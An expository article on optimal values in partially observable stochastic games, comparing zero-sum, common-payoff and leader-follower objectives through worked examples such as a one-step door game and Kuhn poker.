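# Optimal value in zero-sum, common-payoff and leader-follower games with partial observation

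## Partially observable stochastic games and three special classes

A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) models several players who act over a number of time steps in a world that changes as they act and that none of them sees in full. Each player chooses actions based on its own observations and receives its own rewards. Examples include two robots pushing a box without a radio link, two poker players, and a guard facing a burglar who has studied the patrol schedule. POSGs in general have no agreed definition of "the best result", but three restricted classes do: two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, games in which all players share a single reward, and games in which one player announces its policy before the other chooses.

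The first class, zero-sum games, goes back to John von Neumann, who proved the minimax theorem for two-person zero-sum games in 1928, according to *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) added a state that changes during play, creating what Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. Games with an announced policy are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), a conference paper from 2000 reissued online in 2013, introduced the Dec-POMDP, the shared-reward class under partial observation. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) presented the first exact dynamic programming algorithm for POSGs.

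### The model

A POSG with $n$ players consists of:

- a finite set $S$ of states and a starting distribution $b_0$ over them;
- for each player $i$, a finite set $A^i$ of actions and a finite set $Z^i$ of observations;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the state moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the players take the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$;
- observation probabilities $O(z \mid a, s')$, the chance that the players then receive the observations $z = (z^1, \dots, z^n)$;
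- a reward function $r^i(s, a)$ for each player;
- a horizon $\ell$, the number of time steps, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

At each step, all players act simultaneously. Each player then collects its reward, the state transitions, and each player receives only its own part of $z$. Turn-based games also fit this model, since the modeller can give the waiting player actions that have no effect.

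In the test problem from the 2004 paper by Bernstein and colleagues, two nodes share a broadcast channel, and each has a buffer that holds one message. At every step, each node either sends or waits. If exactly one sends, the message goes through and both nodes receive a reward of 1. If both send, the messages collide and neither does. Each node then gets a noisy signal of whether a message got through. An emptied buffer refills with probability 0.9 at the first node and 0.1 at the second. The game has five states, and each player has two actions and two observations. The problem is difficult because neither node can observe whether the other has a message to send.

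### Histories, policies and returns

All that a player can act on is its private history, the record of its own actions and observations so far:

$$h^i_t = (a^i_0, z^i_1, a^i_1, \dots, a^i_{t-1}, z^i_t),$$

with $h^i_0$ empty. Rewards are absent from this record. If a player is supposed to notice its reward during play, the modeller has to write it into the observations.

A decision rule $\delta^i_t$ maps each private history at step $t$ to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. A policy $\pi^i = (\delta^i_0, \dots, \delta^i_{\ell-1})$ consists of one decision rule per step. A deterministic policy never randomises and can be drawn as a tree, where the root holds the first action and each observation leads down a branch to the next action. The number of deterministic policies grows quickly with the number of steps. In the broadcast game, a four-step tree has 1 + 2 + 4 +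 8 = 15 nodes with two possible actions at each, so each player has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ deterministic policies, and there are about a billion pairs. The best pair has an expected value of 3.89 when both buffers start full, compared with an upper bound of 4.

A player can randomize in two ways. It can choose an action at random at each history, or it can draw a whole deterministic policy at random before play begins and follow it throughout. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that the two are equivalent for players who forget nothing, so we can treat a random policy here as a probability distribution over trees.

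Once every player has a policy, the game is just a random process, and player $i$'s expected return is

$$V^i(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\ell-1} \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

To evaluate given policies, one works backwards from the last step, where the expected remaining return is just the expected reward. At each earlier step, it is the expected reward at that step plus $\gamma$ times the expected remaining return from the next step, averaged over the next state and observations. This is conceptually easy because it involves no optimization, though the number of histories can make it slow.

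### Best responses and Nash equilibria

Suppose that player $i$ knows the policies of all the other players, written $\pi^{-i}$. A best response is a policy that maximises $V^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$. Finding one is a problem for a single decision-maker, who can treat the other players as part of the environment: their policies turn their private histories into action probabilities, much as the transition table turns a state into the next state. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* (Cunha, Castellini and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by casting the best-response problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent in a world with a hidden state. Here the hidden state is the original state together with the other players' private histories.

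The reduction still works if an opponent draws its policy at random and keeps the draw secret, because the drawn policy can be included in the hidden state. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) treats opponents with a fixed amount of memory this way. In a one-sided game, one player sees the state and everything the other does and observes. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) explains that the less informed player has to solve a POMDP, while the informed player has the easier problem of solving an ordinary Markov decision process, where the state is visible.

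All best responses to the same $\pi^{-i}$ have the same return by definition. At least one of them is deterministic, because a lottery over trees cannot have a higher return than the best tree in it. If a lottery is a best response, so is every tree it draws with positive probability.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. At least one exists whenever the players and their deterministic policies are finite in number, as they are here. The trouble is that there may be several. The stag hunt, a textbook coordination game, shows it in two lines. It is a POSG with one state and one step, and each cell gives the row player's reward first:

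| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting hare yields 2 whatever the other player does, while hunting stag yields 4 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 if they hunt hare. Both hunting stag is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin and has an expected payoff of 2.

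The definition of equilibrium does not determine which of these results is *the* value of the game. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports that, in a version of the game played on a nine-by-nine grid with these same payoffs, the outcome depended on the learning agents' risk aversion, a setting that is not in the payoff table. The more cautious agents settled on hare and the bolder ones on stag.

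Both players prefer the value 4 in this example, but some games have no equilibrium that is best for both. If the rewards are instead (3, 1) when both pick the first action, (1, 3) when both pick the second, and (0, 0) otherwise, both matching outcomes are equilibria, but each player prefers a different one. In the only other equilibrium, both players randomize and each gets an expected reward of only 0.75. Defining an optimal value therefore requires restricting the game.

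### Three restrictions, three objectives

In a **zero-sum game** there are two players and $r^2 = -r^1$. The value to player 1 is

$$V^* = \max_{\pi^1} \min_{\pi^2} V^1(\pi^1, \pi^2),$$

the largest return that player 1 can guarantee against any opponent. All Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game yield this one number, even when there are many of them. Random policies matter in this class. A player who must match an opponent's coin for a stake of 1 can guarantee only −1 with a deterministic choice, and 0 by tossing.

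In a **common-payoff game**, or Dec-POMDP, $r^1 = \dots = r^n$, and with one return $V$ for everybody the objective is

$$V^* = \max_{\pi^1} \cdots \max_{\pi^n} V(\pi^1, \dots, \pi^n).$$

The two names denote the same object by definition in the classification given by *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Random policies do no better than deterministic ones in this class, because one can start from any joint policy and replace each player's policy in turn with a deterministic best response without lowering the common return.

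An optimal joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, since a player who could improve its own return would improve everybody's, but a Nash equilibrium need not be optimal. If the stag hunt paid both players 4 for two stags, 2 for two hares and 0 for a mismatch, two hares would still be an equilibrium, at half the optimal value. So it is not enough for each member of a team to respond well to the rest, and Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, warn robot designers against running single-agent methods side by side for a similar reason. The objective assumes that a planner chooses all the policies together before play and gives them to the players. Without a planner the value is still well defined, but Garrido-Merchán points out that it does not indicate which of several optimal joint actions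 each player will pick, and players who guess differently can end up with a joint action that is not optimal.

A well-defined value can still be hard to find. Bernstein and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with value at least $K$ when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. With two or more players, this problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

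In a **leader-follower game** player 1, the leader, publicly commits to a policy, and player 2, the follower, answers with a best response. Writing $BR(\pi^1)$ for the set of the follower's best responses, the objective is

$$V^* = \max_{\pi^1} \; \max_{\pi^2 \in BR(\pi^1)} V^1(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

The second maximum means that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one that is best for the leader. A solution is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE). The follower knows the leader's policy, including its probabilities, but not which actions the leader will draw, so the leader may benefit from randomising. A follower who only best-responds gains nothing from randomising. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the leader randomise and restricts the follower to deterministic decision rules.

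The first two classes restrict the rewards. Commitment instead changes which player knows the other's policy, so it can apply to any two-player game, including games from the first two classes. If the rewards are zero-sum, the follower's best responses are exactly the policies that minimise $V^1$, and the leader-follower formula becomes the max-min formula. If the rewards are common, the best responses are the policies that maximise the shared return, and the formula becomes the double maximum. Commitment therefore affects the value only when the players' interests partly conflict.

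These three formulas come from Cunha and colleagues, who describe all three solutions as Nash equilibria. That is right for the first two but not true in general for the third, because nothing in the formula makes the leader's policy a best response to the follower's. Once the follower has chosen a policy, the leader might well gain by switching to a different one, but the commitment prevents this.

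### Beliefs, value functions and convexity

The value of a game is a single number for a given starting point, while the optimal value function assigns to every situation that could arise at a given step the value attainable from there on. Algorithms need this function even when the user only wants the value at the starting point, because comparing two actions now means comparing the situations they lead to.

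With a single player the situation is easy to describe. It is the belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given what the player has done and seen. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns the belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$, with

$$b'(s') \propto O(z \mid a, s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

Consider an operator with a machine that is either sound or faulty. Running it earns 10 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is faulty; leaving it off and renting out the floor space earns 2 either way. If $b$ is the probability of a fault, running is worth $10 - 20b$, and the optimal value function for this one decision is

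$$V(b) = \max(10 - 20b,\; 2).$$

At $b = 0.25$ the value is 5. The function decreases until $b = 0.4$ and is constant after that.

This function is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. A maximum of linear functions is always convex, and if there are finitely many of them it is also piecewise linear. For a concave function, the line never runs above the graph, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. In 1973 Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik proved that the optimal value functions of finite-horizon POMDPs are piecewise linear and convex in the belief. Each policy tree contributes one linear function, and the player chooses the best tree for its belief.

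Convexity also means that free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker. Suppose the operator has a warning light that comes on with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is sound. Starting from $b = 0.25$, the light comes on with probability 0.35 and raises the belief in a fault to about 0.57, so the operator rents out the space and earns 2. Otherwise the belief drops to about 0.08, and running the machine is worth about 8.46. The average value is 6.2, compared with 5 without the light. The two new beliefs average out to the old one, so convexity guarantees that the average of their values is at least the old value.

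When an opponent uses the information to lower the value, the same reasoning gives a concave function. For example, if an adversary who knew only $b$ chose between the operator's two payoffs, the operator would get $\min(10 - 20b, 2)$. The value functions of zero-sum games combine convex and concave structure.

Having several players creates a further problem, which is central to the 2004 paper by Bernstein and colleagues. The players see different things and so have different beliefs, which leaves no shared belief on which to define the value function. Bernstein and colleagues therefore gave each player a belief over both the state and the other players' remaining policy trees. Later work mostly uses occupancy states, which are joint distributions over the state and all private histories.

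### Long horizons in place of infinite ones

Many problems have no natural last step, and no algorithm can solve infinite-horizon POSGs exactly in general. Discounting offers a way out. Let $m$ be a bound on the size of any one-step reward. Everything from step $\ell$ onwards then contributes at most

$$\sum_{t=\ell}^{\infty} \gamma^t m = \frac{\gamma^{\ell} m}{1-\gamma},$$

and this is no more than a chosen error $\varepsilon$ once

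$$\ell \ge \log_{\gamma} \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{m}.$$

If rewards are at most 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 requires 44 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 requires 688.

The bound concerns the return of one fixed joint policy. It carries over to the value in zero-sum and common-payoff games, because if truncating the game changes no return by more than $\varepsilon$, it changes a maximum or max-min of returns by at most $\varepsilon$ too. Cunha and colleagues state the approximation for POSG solutions in general, but it can fail for the value of a leader-follower game, because truncation may change which responses are best for the follower. Suppose that the leader has nothing to decide and the follower chooses once, at the start, between left and right. Left gives the leader 1 and right gives the leader 0. The follower receives 1 immediately for going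 right, or $1-\gamma$ at every step forever for going left, which also has a discounted total of 1. In the infinite game the follower is indifferent and breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so the leader's value is 1. If the game is truncated at any finite $\ell$, left gives the follower only $1 - \gamma^{\ell}$, so the follower goes right and the leader's value is 0. The argument establishes the bound only for the return under a given policy, which is how Dibangoye and colleagues state it.

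One can also keep the infinite horizon and shorten the players' memories. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (Sang and Maheshwari, 2026) restricts players to the most recent stretch of public and private information, which leaves a game with finitely many states and actions. Any Nash equilibrium of this shortened game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, in which no player can gain more than some $\varepsilon$ by deviating, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the memory window grows. The assumptions are demanding. Old information must lose its influence over time, and what can be inferred from the public record about the hidden state and the players' private information must not depend on the policies in use. Poker violates the second condition, since how much a bet reveals about a hand depends on how often the bettor bluffs.

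## One door, two players: the same game under three payoff rules

Two players stand before a closed door. It hides a treasure with probability $p$ and a tiger otherwise, and neither player knows which. Each either listens or opens the door, without seeing what the other does, and then the game is over. If both listen, the payoff is 1. If both open, the payoff is 2 with the treasure and −2 with the tiger. If only one opens, the payoff is 0.

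The game comes from Cunha and colleagues, whose version mentions two doors, although a single probability determines all the payoffs. It is about as small as a POSG can get, with two hidden states and one step. Listening doesn't help, because the game ends before anyone can act on what they hear. Every private history is empty, so a policy is just a probability of opening, and $p$ fully describes the situation. The optimal value function is therefore a curve over the interval from 0 to 1, and we can keep the game fixed, change only who receives the payoff, and compare the curves.

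When both players open, the expected payoff is $2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$. Call this number $m$. The expected payoffs are:

| | Listen | Open |
|---|---|---|
| **Listen** | 1 | 0 |
| **Open** | 0 | $m$ |

$m$ rises from −2, when the tiger is certain, to 2, when the treasure is certain. It is 0 at $p = 1/2$ and reaches 1, the payoff for listening together, at $p = 3/4$.

### Equal rewards

Suppose that both players receive the payoff. Each deterministic joint policy then has an expected return that is linear in $p$: 1 if both listen, $4p - 2$ if both open, and 0 if they do different things. Random policies do no better in a common-payoff game, so the value is the highest of these lines:

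$$V(p) = \max(1,\; 4p - 2).$$

The curve is flat at 1 until $p = 3/4$ and then climbs to 2. It is piecewise linear and convex, like the lone machine operator's value function. Cunha and colleagues give a short proof that the value function of every Dec-POMDP has this shape at every step, with occupancy states in place of $p$. They credit the result to work from 2016.

Convexity again means that free information cannot lower the team's expected payoff, provided that both players receive it. At $p = 1/2$ the team gets 1. If both players learned what was behind the door, they would get 2 half of the time and 1 the other half, or 1.5 on average.

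As in the stag hunt with shared rewards, not every equilibrium reaches this value. At $p = 0.9$, opening together is worth 1.6, and the game has three Nash equilibria:

- Both open, for a return of 1.6.
- Both listen, for a return of 1. A player who switched to opening alone would get 0.
- Both randomise. If the other player opens with probability $x$, listening is worth $1 - x$ and opening is worth $1.6x$. These are equal at $x = 1/2.6 \approx 0.385$, and either action then yields about 0.615.

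Only the first equilibrium is an optimal joint policy. In the random equilibrium, the players choose different actions 47% of the time, so it is worth less than even the equilibrium where both listen. Both listening remains an equilibrium at every $p$, so neither player gains by switching alone, however sure they are of the treasure.

### Opposed rewards

In the zero-sum game, player 1 receives the payoff and player 2 loses the same amount. Player 1 wants the two actions to match, at least when the door is promising, and player 2 wants them to differ.

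Let $q$ be the probability with which player 1 opens. If player 2 listens, player 1 expects $1 - q$. If player 2 opens, player 1 expects $q(4p - 2)$. Player 1 can count only on the smaller of the two, so the value is

$$V(p) = \max_{0 \le q \le 1} \min\bigl(1 - q,\; q(4p - 2)\bigr).$$

For $p \le 1/2$, the term $q(4p - 2)$ is never positive, so player 1 does best by listening, which guarantees 0. If player 2 opens, player 1 gets 0 from listening and $4p - 2 \le 0$ from opening. Player 2 can therefore prevent player 1 from getting more than 0, and the value is 0.

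For $p$ above 1/2, raising $q$ lowers $1 - q$ and raises $q(4p - 2)$. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, which is where player 2 is indifferent between listening and opening. Solving $1 - q = q(4p - 2)$ gives

$$q = \frac{1}{4p - 1}, \qquad V(p) = \frac{4p - 2}{4p - 1}.$$

Player 2 can cap the payment at the same number by also opening with probability $1/(4p-1)$, because player 1 then expects $(4p-2)/(4p-1)$ from either action. So neither player can do better against an opponent who plays this way. This is an instance of the general minimax argument, which Kuhn poker will illustrate.

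At $p = 0.9$ the value is about 0.615, which equals the return of the random equilibrium under equal rewards. The two are equal because a player who opens with probability 0.385 fixes the expected payoff at 0.615 whatever the other player does, whether teammate or opponent. A team that fails to coordinate and plays the random equilibrium therefore gets only what one member could have guaranteed against an opponent.

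Player 1 opens with probability 0.96 at $p = 0.51$ but only 1/3 when the treasure is certain. At $p = 0.51$, opening together is worth almost nothing, so player 1 has to open nearly always to earn anything from an opponent who opens. When the treasure is certain, opening together is worth 2, so player 1 can open less often and listen the rest of the time, in case the opponent listens too. At $p = 1/2$, player 1's best policy jumps from never opening to almost always opening, but the value does not jump, because every choice of $q$ guarantees exactly 0 there.

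The fraction in the formula is typical of such games. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) notes a consequence of an older theorem of Snow and Shapley for payoff matrices whose entries are linear in a parameter, up to constants. If player 2's optimal policy is unique for every value of the parameter, it is a ratio of polynomials in that parameter on each of finitely many intervals. The door game follows this pattern, since player 2 always opens for $p$ up to 1/2 and opens with probability $1/(4p-1)$ for larger $p$.

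### A maximum of concave functions

The zero-sum curve is flat at 0 until $p = 1/2$, where it turns upward with a slope of 4. The slope then falls to 4/9 at $p = 1$. The curve is not convex, because its value at $p = 3/4$ is 1/2, while the straight line between its points at $p = 1/2$ and $p = 1$ has height 1/3 there. It is also not concave, because its value at $p = 1/2$ is 0, while the line between its points at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ has height 1/3 there.

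The value function is a maximum of concave functions of $p$, one for each policy $q$ of player 1. For a fixed $q$, player 1 is guaranteed $\min(1 - q,\, q(4p - 2))$, which is concave because it is the smaller of two linear functions. For $q = 1/2$, for example, it rises along $2p - 1$ until $p = 3/4$ and then stays at 1/2. Cunha and colleagues prove that every zero-sum POSG has a value function of this form, and they infer from it that the door game's curve is not convex. That inference also needs the numbers above, because a maximum of concave functions can be convex, as it is when the functions are linear.

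In the team game, two lines made up the entire curve. Here, no finite set of policies can produce it, because the best $q$ is different for each $p$ above 1/2.

Public news can now help or hurt player 1. If both players learned what was behind the door, player 1 would get 2/3 when it was the treasure and 0 when it was the tiger, or $2p/3$ on average. That is more than the value without the news for $p$ below 3/4 and less for $p$ between 3/4 and 1. At $p = 0.9$, the news would lower player 1's expectation from 0.615 to 0.6. The informed door game, where only one player learns what is behind the door, is covered separately and uses the present value curve. According to *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025), Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed that the long-run average value of a repeated game with one informed player comes from "concavifying"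 the value function of the game in which nobody uses the state. For an informed maximiser, the result is the smallest concave function that nowhere lies below that value function.

Some theorems give the value of a zero-sum game a simpler shape, but they don't help with the door game. Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers (2016), in *Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information*, study one-shot games in which each player holds some private information, such as a hand of cards. They prove that the value is concave in the probabilities of player 1's possible hands if the probabilities of player 2's hands given each of player 1's are held fixed, and convex in the probabilities of player 2's hands under the matching condition. In the door game, neither player has private information. Each has a single, empty history, whose probability is always 1, so the theorem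 doesn't show how the value depends on $p$. Cunha and colleagues prove a stronger convexity result of the same kind and acknowledge that it is no use at the first step of a game, for the same reason.

### Announcing a policy to a friend or an enemy

In the leader-follower version, player 1 announces $q$ and player 2 responds. With equal rewards, the follower compares $1 - q$ with $q(4p - 2)$ and picks the larger, which is also what the leader receives. The leader's problem is

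$$\max_{0 \le q \le 1} \max\bigl(1 - q,\; q(4p - 2)\bigr).$$

Both terms are linear in $q$, so the best choice is at an endpoint. Announcing "listen" yields 1, and announcing "open" yields $4p - 2$ if that is positive. The optimal value is therefore $\max(1, 4p - 2)$, the same as the team value. The tie-breaking rule has no effect, since responses that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader.

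The announcement helps here even though it leaves the optimal value unchanged. At $p = 0.9$, a leader who has announced "open" leaves the follower a choice between 1.6 and 0, so neither of the two poorer equilibria can arise. A public commitment can thus coordinate the players in place of the planner that the team objective relies on.

With opposed rewards, the follower picks the smaller of the same two numbers. The leader therefore maximises $\min(1 - q,\, q(4p - 2))$, which is the same zero-sum problem as before. Conitzer (2016) states more generally in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that in two-player zero-sum games the best random policies to commit to are exactly the max-min policies. A max-min policy already allows for the worst response, so letting the opponent know its probabilities does not lower the value the player is guaranteed.

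The leader must keep the outcome of the draw secret. If the follower could see the chosen action, announcing "listen" would make the follower open, and announcing "open" would make the follower listen whenever the door was promising. Either way the leader would get 0, whereas a hidden draw secures 0.615 at $p = 0.9$. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) finds the same difference between randomised and deterministic commitments in a game between two firms that assign cars to customers. When the firms may randomise, a single linear program gives the leader's best commitment, which is worth the ordinary zero-sum value, but finding a good commitment without randomising is harder.

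The reduction also appears in experiments with more steps. Dibangoye and colleagues compared six ways of computing a leader's policy in games where both players see the state. One assumes that the follower considers only the next reward, which is generally a poor assumption. It made no difference in the purely cooperative and purely adversarial games, where every method that finished within the ten-minute limit found the same leader value, for example 5.93 over six steps of the broadcast game and 0 in a patrolling game.

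### A follower with her own reward

Between these extremes, the follower can have a reward of her own. The rewards below are a constructed example and do not come from Cunha and colleagues. The leader's payoffs are unchanged. The follower gets 1 for opening the door on the treasure, −1 for opening it on the tiger, and 0 for listening, whatever the leader does.

Opening is worth $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ to her, so she listens if $p$ is below 1/2 and opens if it is above. The leader can only adapt:

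- For $p < 1/2$ the follower listens. The leader listens too and gets 1.
- At $p = 1/2$ she is indifferent. The tie goes in the leader's favour, so she listens and the leader gets 1.
- For $p > 1/2$ she opens. The leader would get 0 by listening and gets $4p - 2$ by opening.

The leader's value is therefore 1 up to and including $p = 1/2$, drops to 0 immediately after, and then follows $4p - 2$:

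| $p$ | $m = 4p-2$ | Equal rewards | Opposed rewards | Constructed follower (leader's value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.615 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 2 |

For any fixed pair of actions, the leader's expected payoff is linear in $p$ and changes by at most 0.04 between $p = 0.50$ and $p = 0.51$. The follower's payoff and her optimal value, $\max(0, 2p - 1)$, also change without a jump. But her best response switches from one action to the other as $p$ rises past $1/2$, so the leader's payoff drops from 1 to nearly 0. The tie-breaking rule only decides which side of this drop $p = 1/2$ falls on. If the follower broke the tie against the leader, the leader's value at that point would be 0.

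Commitment does not affect the outcome in this example, since the follower would act the same way if she had never heard the leader's policy. The example therefore isolates the effect of the players having different rewards. In the next games, the leader's announcement changes how the follower acts.

For any follower, the last column lies between the two before it. The leader can commit to the max-min policy and get at least the zero-sum value, whatever the follower wants, and no follower can give the leader more than the best joint policy does. At $p = 1/2$ these limits are 0 and 1, so the constructed follower takes the leader's value from the top of the range to the bottom.

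Such a jump is impossible under equal or opposed rewards. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) explains why in a related setting, where the follower sees the leader's action before moving. It examines how much the leader can lose if the follower may choose any response within $\varepsilon$ of her best one. In a zero-sum game the leader's guaranteed value does not change, because the exact best response was already the worst for the leader. In a common-payoff game the leader loses at most $\varepsilon$, since the players lose the same amount. In other games there is no such limit. At $p = 0.49$ in the constructed example, opening lowers the follower's payoff by 0.02 and a listening leader's by the full 1.

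This becomes an obstacle when the players have to learn the payoffs from noisy samples. Bai and colleagues construct a pair of two-by-two games in which the leader's safe action always pays 1/2 and the risky action pays 1 or 0, depending on the follower's response. The follower's average rewards for her two responses differ by a small amount $\delta$. The two games differ only in which response she slightly prefers, so the risky action is best in one and the safe action in the other. With $n$ samples, no algorithm can reliably tell the games apart if $\delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{13.5\,n}$, which is 0.0027 for 10,000 samples. In at least one of the games, the leader then gets 1/2 less than the best payoff with probability at least 1/3. More data does not remove the problem, because for any number of samples there is a $\delta$ small enough to cause it.

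The jump in $p$ is not covered by Dibangoye and colleagues' result that the leader's optimal value function is uniformly continuous, because their function takes a "credible set" as its input instead of a belief. A credible set contains the occupancy states that the follower's possible policies could have produced given the leader's decisions so far, in games where both players see the state. Even for credible sets the claim looks too strong, because a slight change in the leader's earlier probabilities moves the credible set only slightly but can still make the follower switch from one best response to another. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) describes a game in which the leader's payoff jumps in this way at the optimal commitment, so the ideal policy does badly if the follower has to estimate it from a limited number of observations.

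### Estimating one value from others

Planning algorithms compute values at a limited number of beliefs and have to infer the rest. Suppose an algorithm has solved the door game at $p = 0.5$ and $p = 1$ and needs the value at $p = 0.75$.

With equal rewards, the two known values are 1 and 2. Convexity puts the value at $p = 0.75$ on or below the line between them, so it is at most 1.5. The two joint policies found so far, both listening and both opening, each have a linear return that the algorithm can evaluate at any $p$. Both return 1 at $p = 0.75$, so the value there is between 1 and 1.5. The true value is 1. Since the value curve consists of only these two lines, the lower estimate happens to be exact at every other belief too.

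With opposed rewards, the line between two known values doesn't bound the values between them, because the curve can run above or below it, but policies from one belief still give bounds at others. For example, at $p = 1$ both players open with probability 1/3. If player 1 keeps this policy at $p = 0.75$, the worst case is $\min(2/3, 1/3) = 1/3$, and if player 2 keeps it, player 1 can get at most $\max(2/3, 1/3) = 2/3$. The true value, 1/2, lies between these bounds. A maximum of concave functions is useful in practice because each old policy of player 1 guarantees a payoff at every belief, while each old policy of player 2 caps the value there. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) represents the value function in a related form, as a maximum over sets of linear functions with a minimum inside each set.

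A cruder method uses only a limit on how steep the curve can be. No entry of the payoff matrix changes by more than $4|p - p'|$ between two beliefs, so the zero-sum value cannot either, a property called Lipschitz continuity. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) reports that the conditional convexity found by Wiggers and colleagues is not enough on its own to extend values from one occupancy state to another, and that later work therefore combined it with Lipschitz continuity. For the door, Lipschitz continuity alone puts the value at $p = 0.75$ between −1/3 and 1, a range four times as wide as the one from the old policies. Cunha and colleagues also criticize Lipschitz bounds in general as too loose. The constant 4 cannot be lowered for the whole curve, because the curve has that slope just above $p = 1/2$.

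With the constructed follower, the leader's value at one belief can be far from the values at nearby beliefs. It is 1 at 0.5 and 0.4 at 0.6, but only 0.04 at 0.51. An algorithm cannot rely on convexity or a limit on steepness, and Cunha and colleagues point out that leader-follower games lack the fallback that zero-sum games have at the first step. The algorithm can still get a correct lower bound from an old leader policy, but it must solve the follower's best-response problem again at the new belief because she may not respond as she did before.

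An estimated belief is safe to use only within a region of beliefs where the follower's best response stays the same, so the algorithm has to find the borders of these regions. *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021) reaches this conclusion for games in which the follower knows the state and her value is constant on each region. In the door game, the only border is at $p = 1/2$, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate of $p$ has little effect unless the true $p$ is within 0.01 of $1/2$.

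## Kuhn poker: many equilibria, one value

In poker, unlike in the door game, each player has private information. Players see their own hand but not their opponent's, and their bets reveal some information about it. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduced poker to three cards and one round of betting, which made the game small enough to solve completely by hand.

### The rules

The cards are 1, 2 and 3. Each player pays an ante of 1 and draws a card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 passes or bets 1, player 2 replies, and if a pass meets a bet, player 1 chooses once more. A hand can end in five ways:

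| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | | Higher card wins 1 |
| Pass | Bet | Fold | Player 2 wins 1 |
| Pass | Bet | Call | Higher card wins 2 |
| Bet | Fold | | Player 1 wins 1 |
| Bet | Call | | Higher card wins 2 |

When Kuhn poker is written as a POSG, the hidden state records the deal and the betting so far. Players in the model observe only after acting, so the game opens with a step in which their actions do nothing and they receive their cards. Three betting steps follow.

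Player 1 has three plans for each card (bet, pass and fold, pass and call), which makes $3^3 = 27$ deterministic policies. Player 2 has four plans per card and so 64 policies. Most of them are plainly poor. Nobody should call with a 1 or fold a 3. With a 2, player 1 may as well pass first, because an immediate bet drives out the 1 and gets called by the 3. Similar reasoning tells player 2 to pass with a 2 after a pass, and to bet with a 3. Five probabilities remain:

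- $\alpha$, that player 1 bets at once with a 1, which is a bluff;
- $\beta$, that player 1 calls with a 2 after passing;
- $\gamma$, that player 1 bets at once with a 3;
- $\xi$, that player 2 bets with a 1 after a pass, also a bluff;
- $\eta$, that player 2 calls a bet with a 2.

### The equilibria

Kuhn found that player 1 has a whole family of equilibrium policies. Any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 will do, provided that

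$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{3}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\gamma + 1}{3}.$$

Player 2 has only one, $\xi = \eta = 1/3$. In every case player 1 loses 1/18 per hand on average.

Averaging player 1's payoff over the six equally likely deals gives

$$u = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[\alpha - \beta + \xi(3\beta - \gamma - 1) + \eta(\gamma - 3\alpha)\bigr].$$

If player 1 uses a policy from the family, both round brackets are zero and $\alpha - \beta = -1/3$, so $u = -1/18$ whatever $\xi$ and $\eta$ are. Grouping the same terms by player 1's probabilities gives

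$$u = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[\alpha(1 - 3\eta) + \beta(3\xi - 1) + \gamma(\eta - \xi) - \xi\bigr],$$

and with $\xi = \eta = 1/3$ everything but the last term disappears. Neither player can then change the result by adjusting these probabilities.

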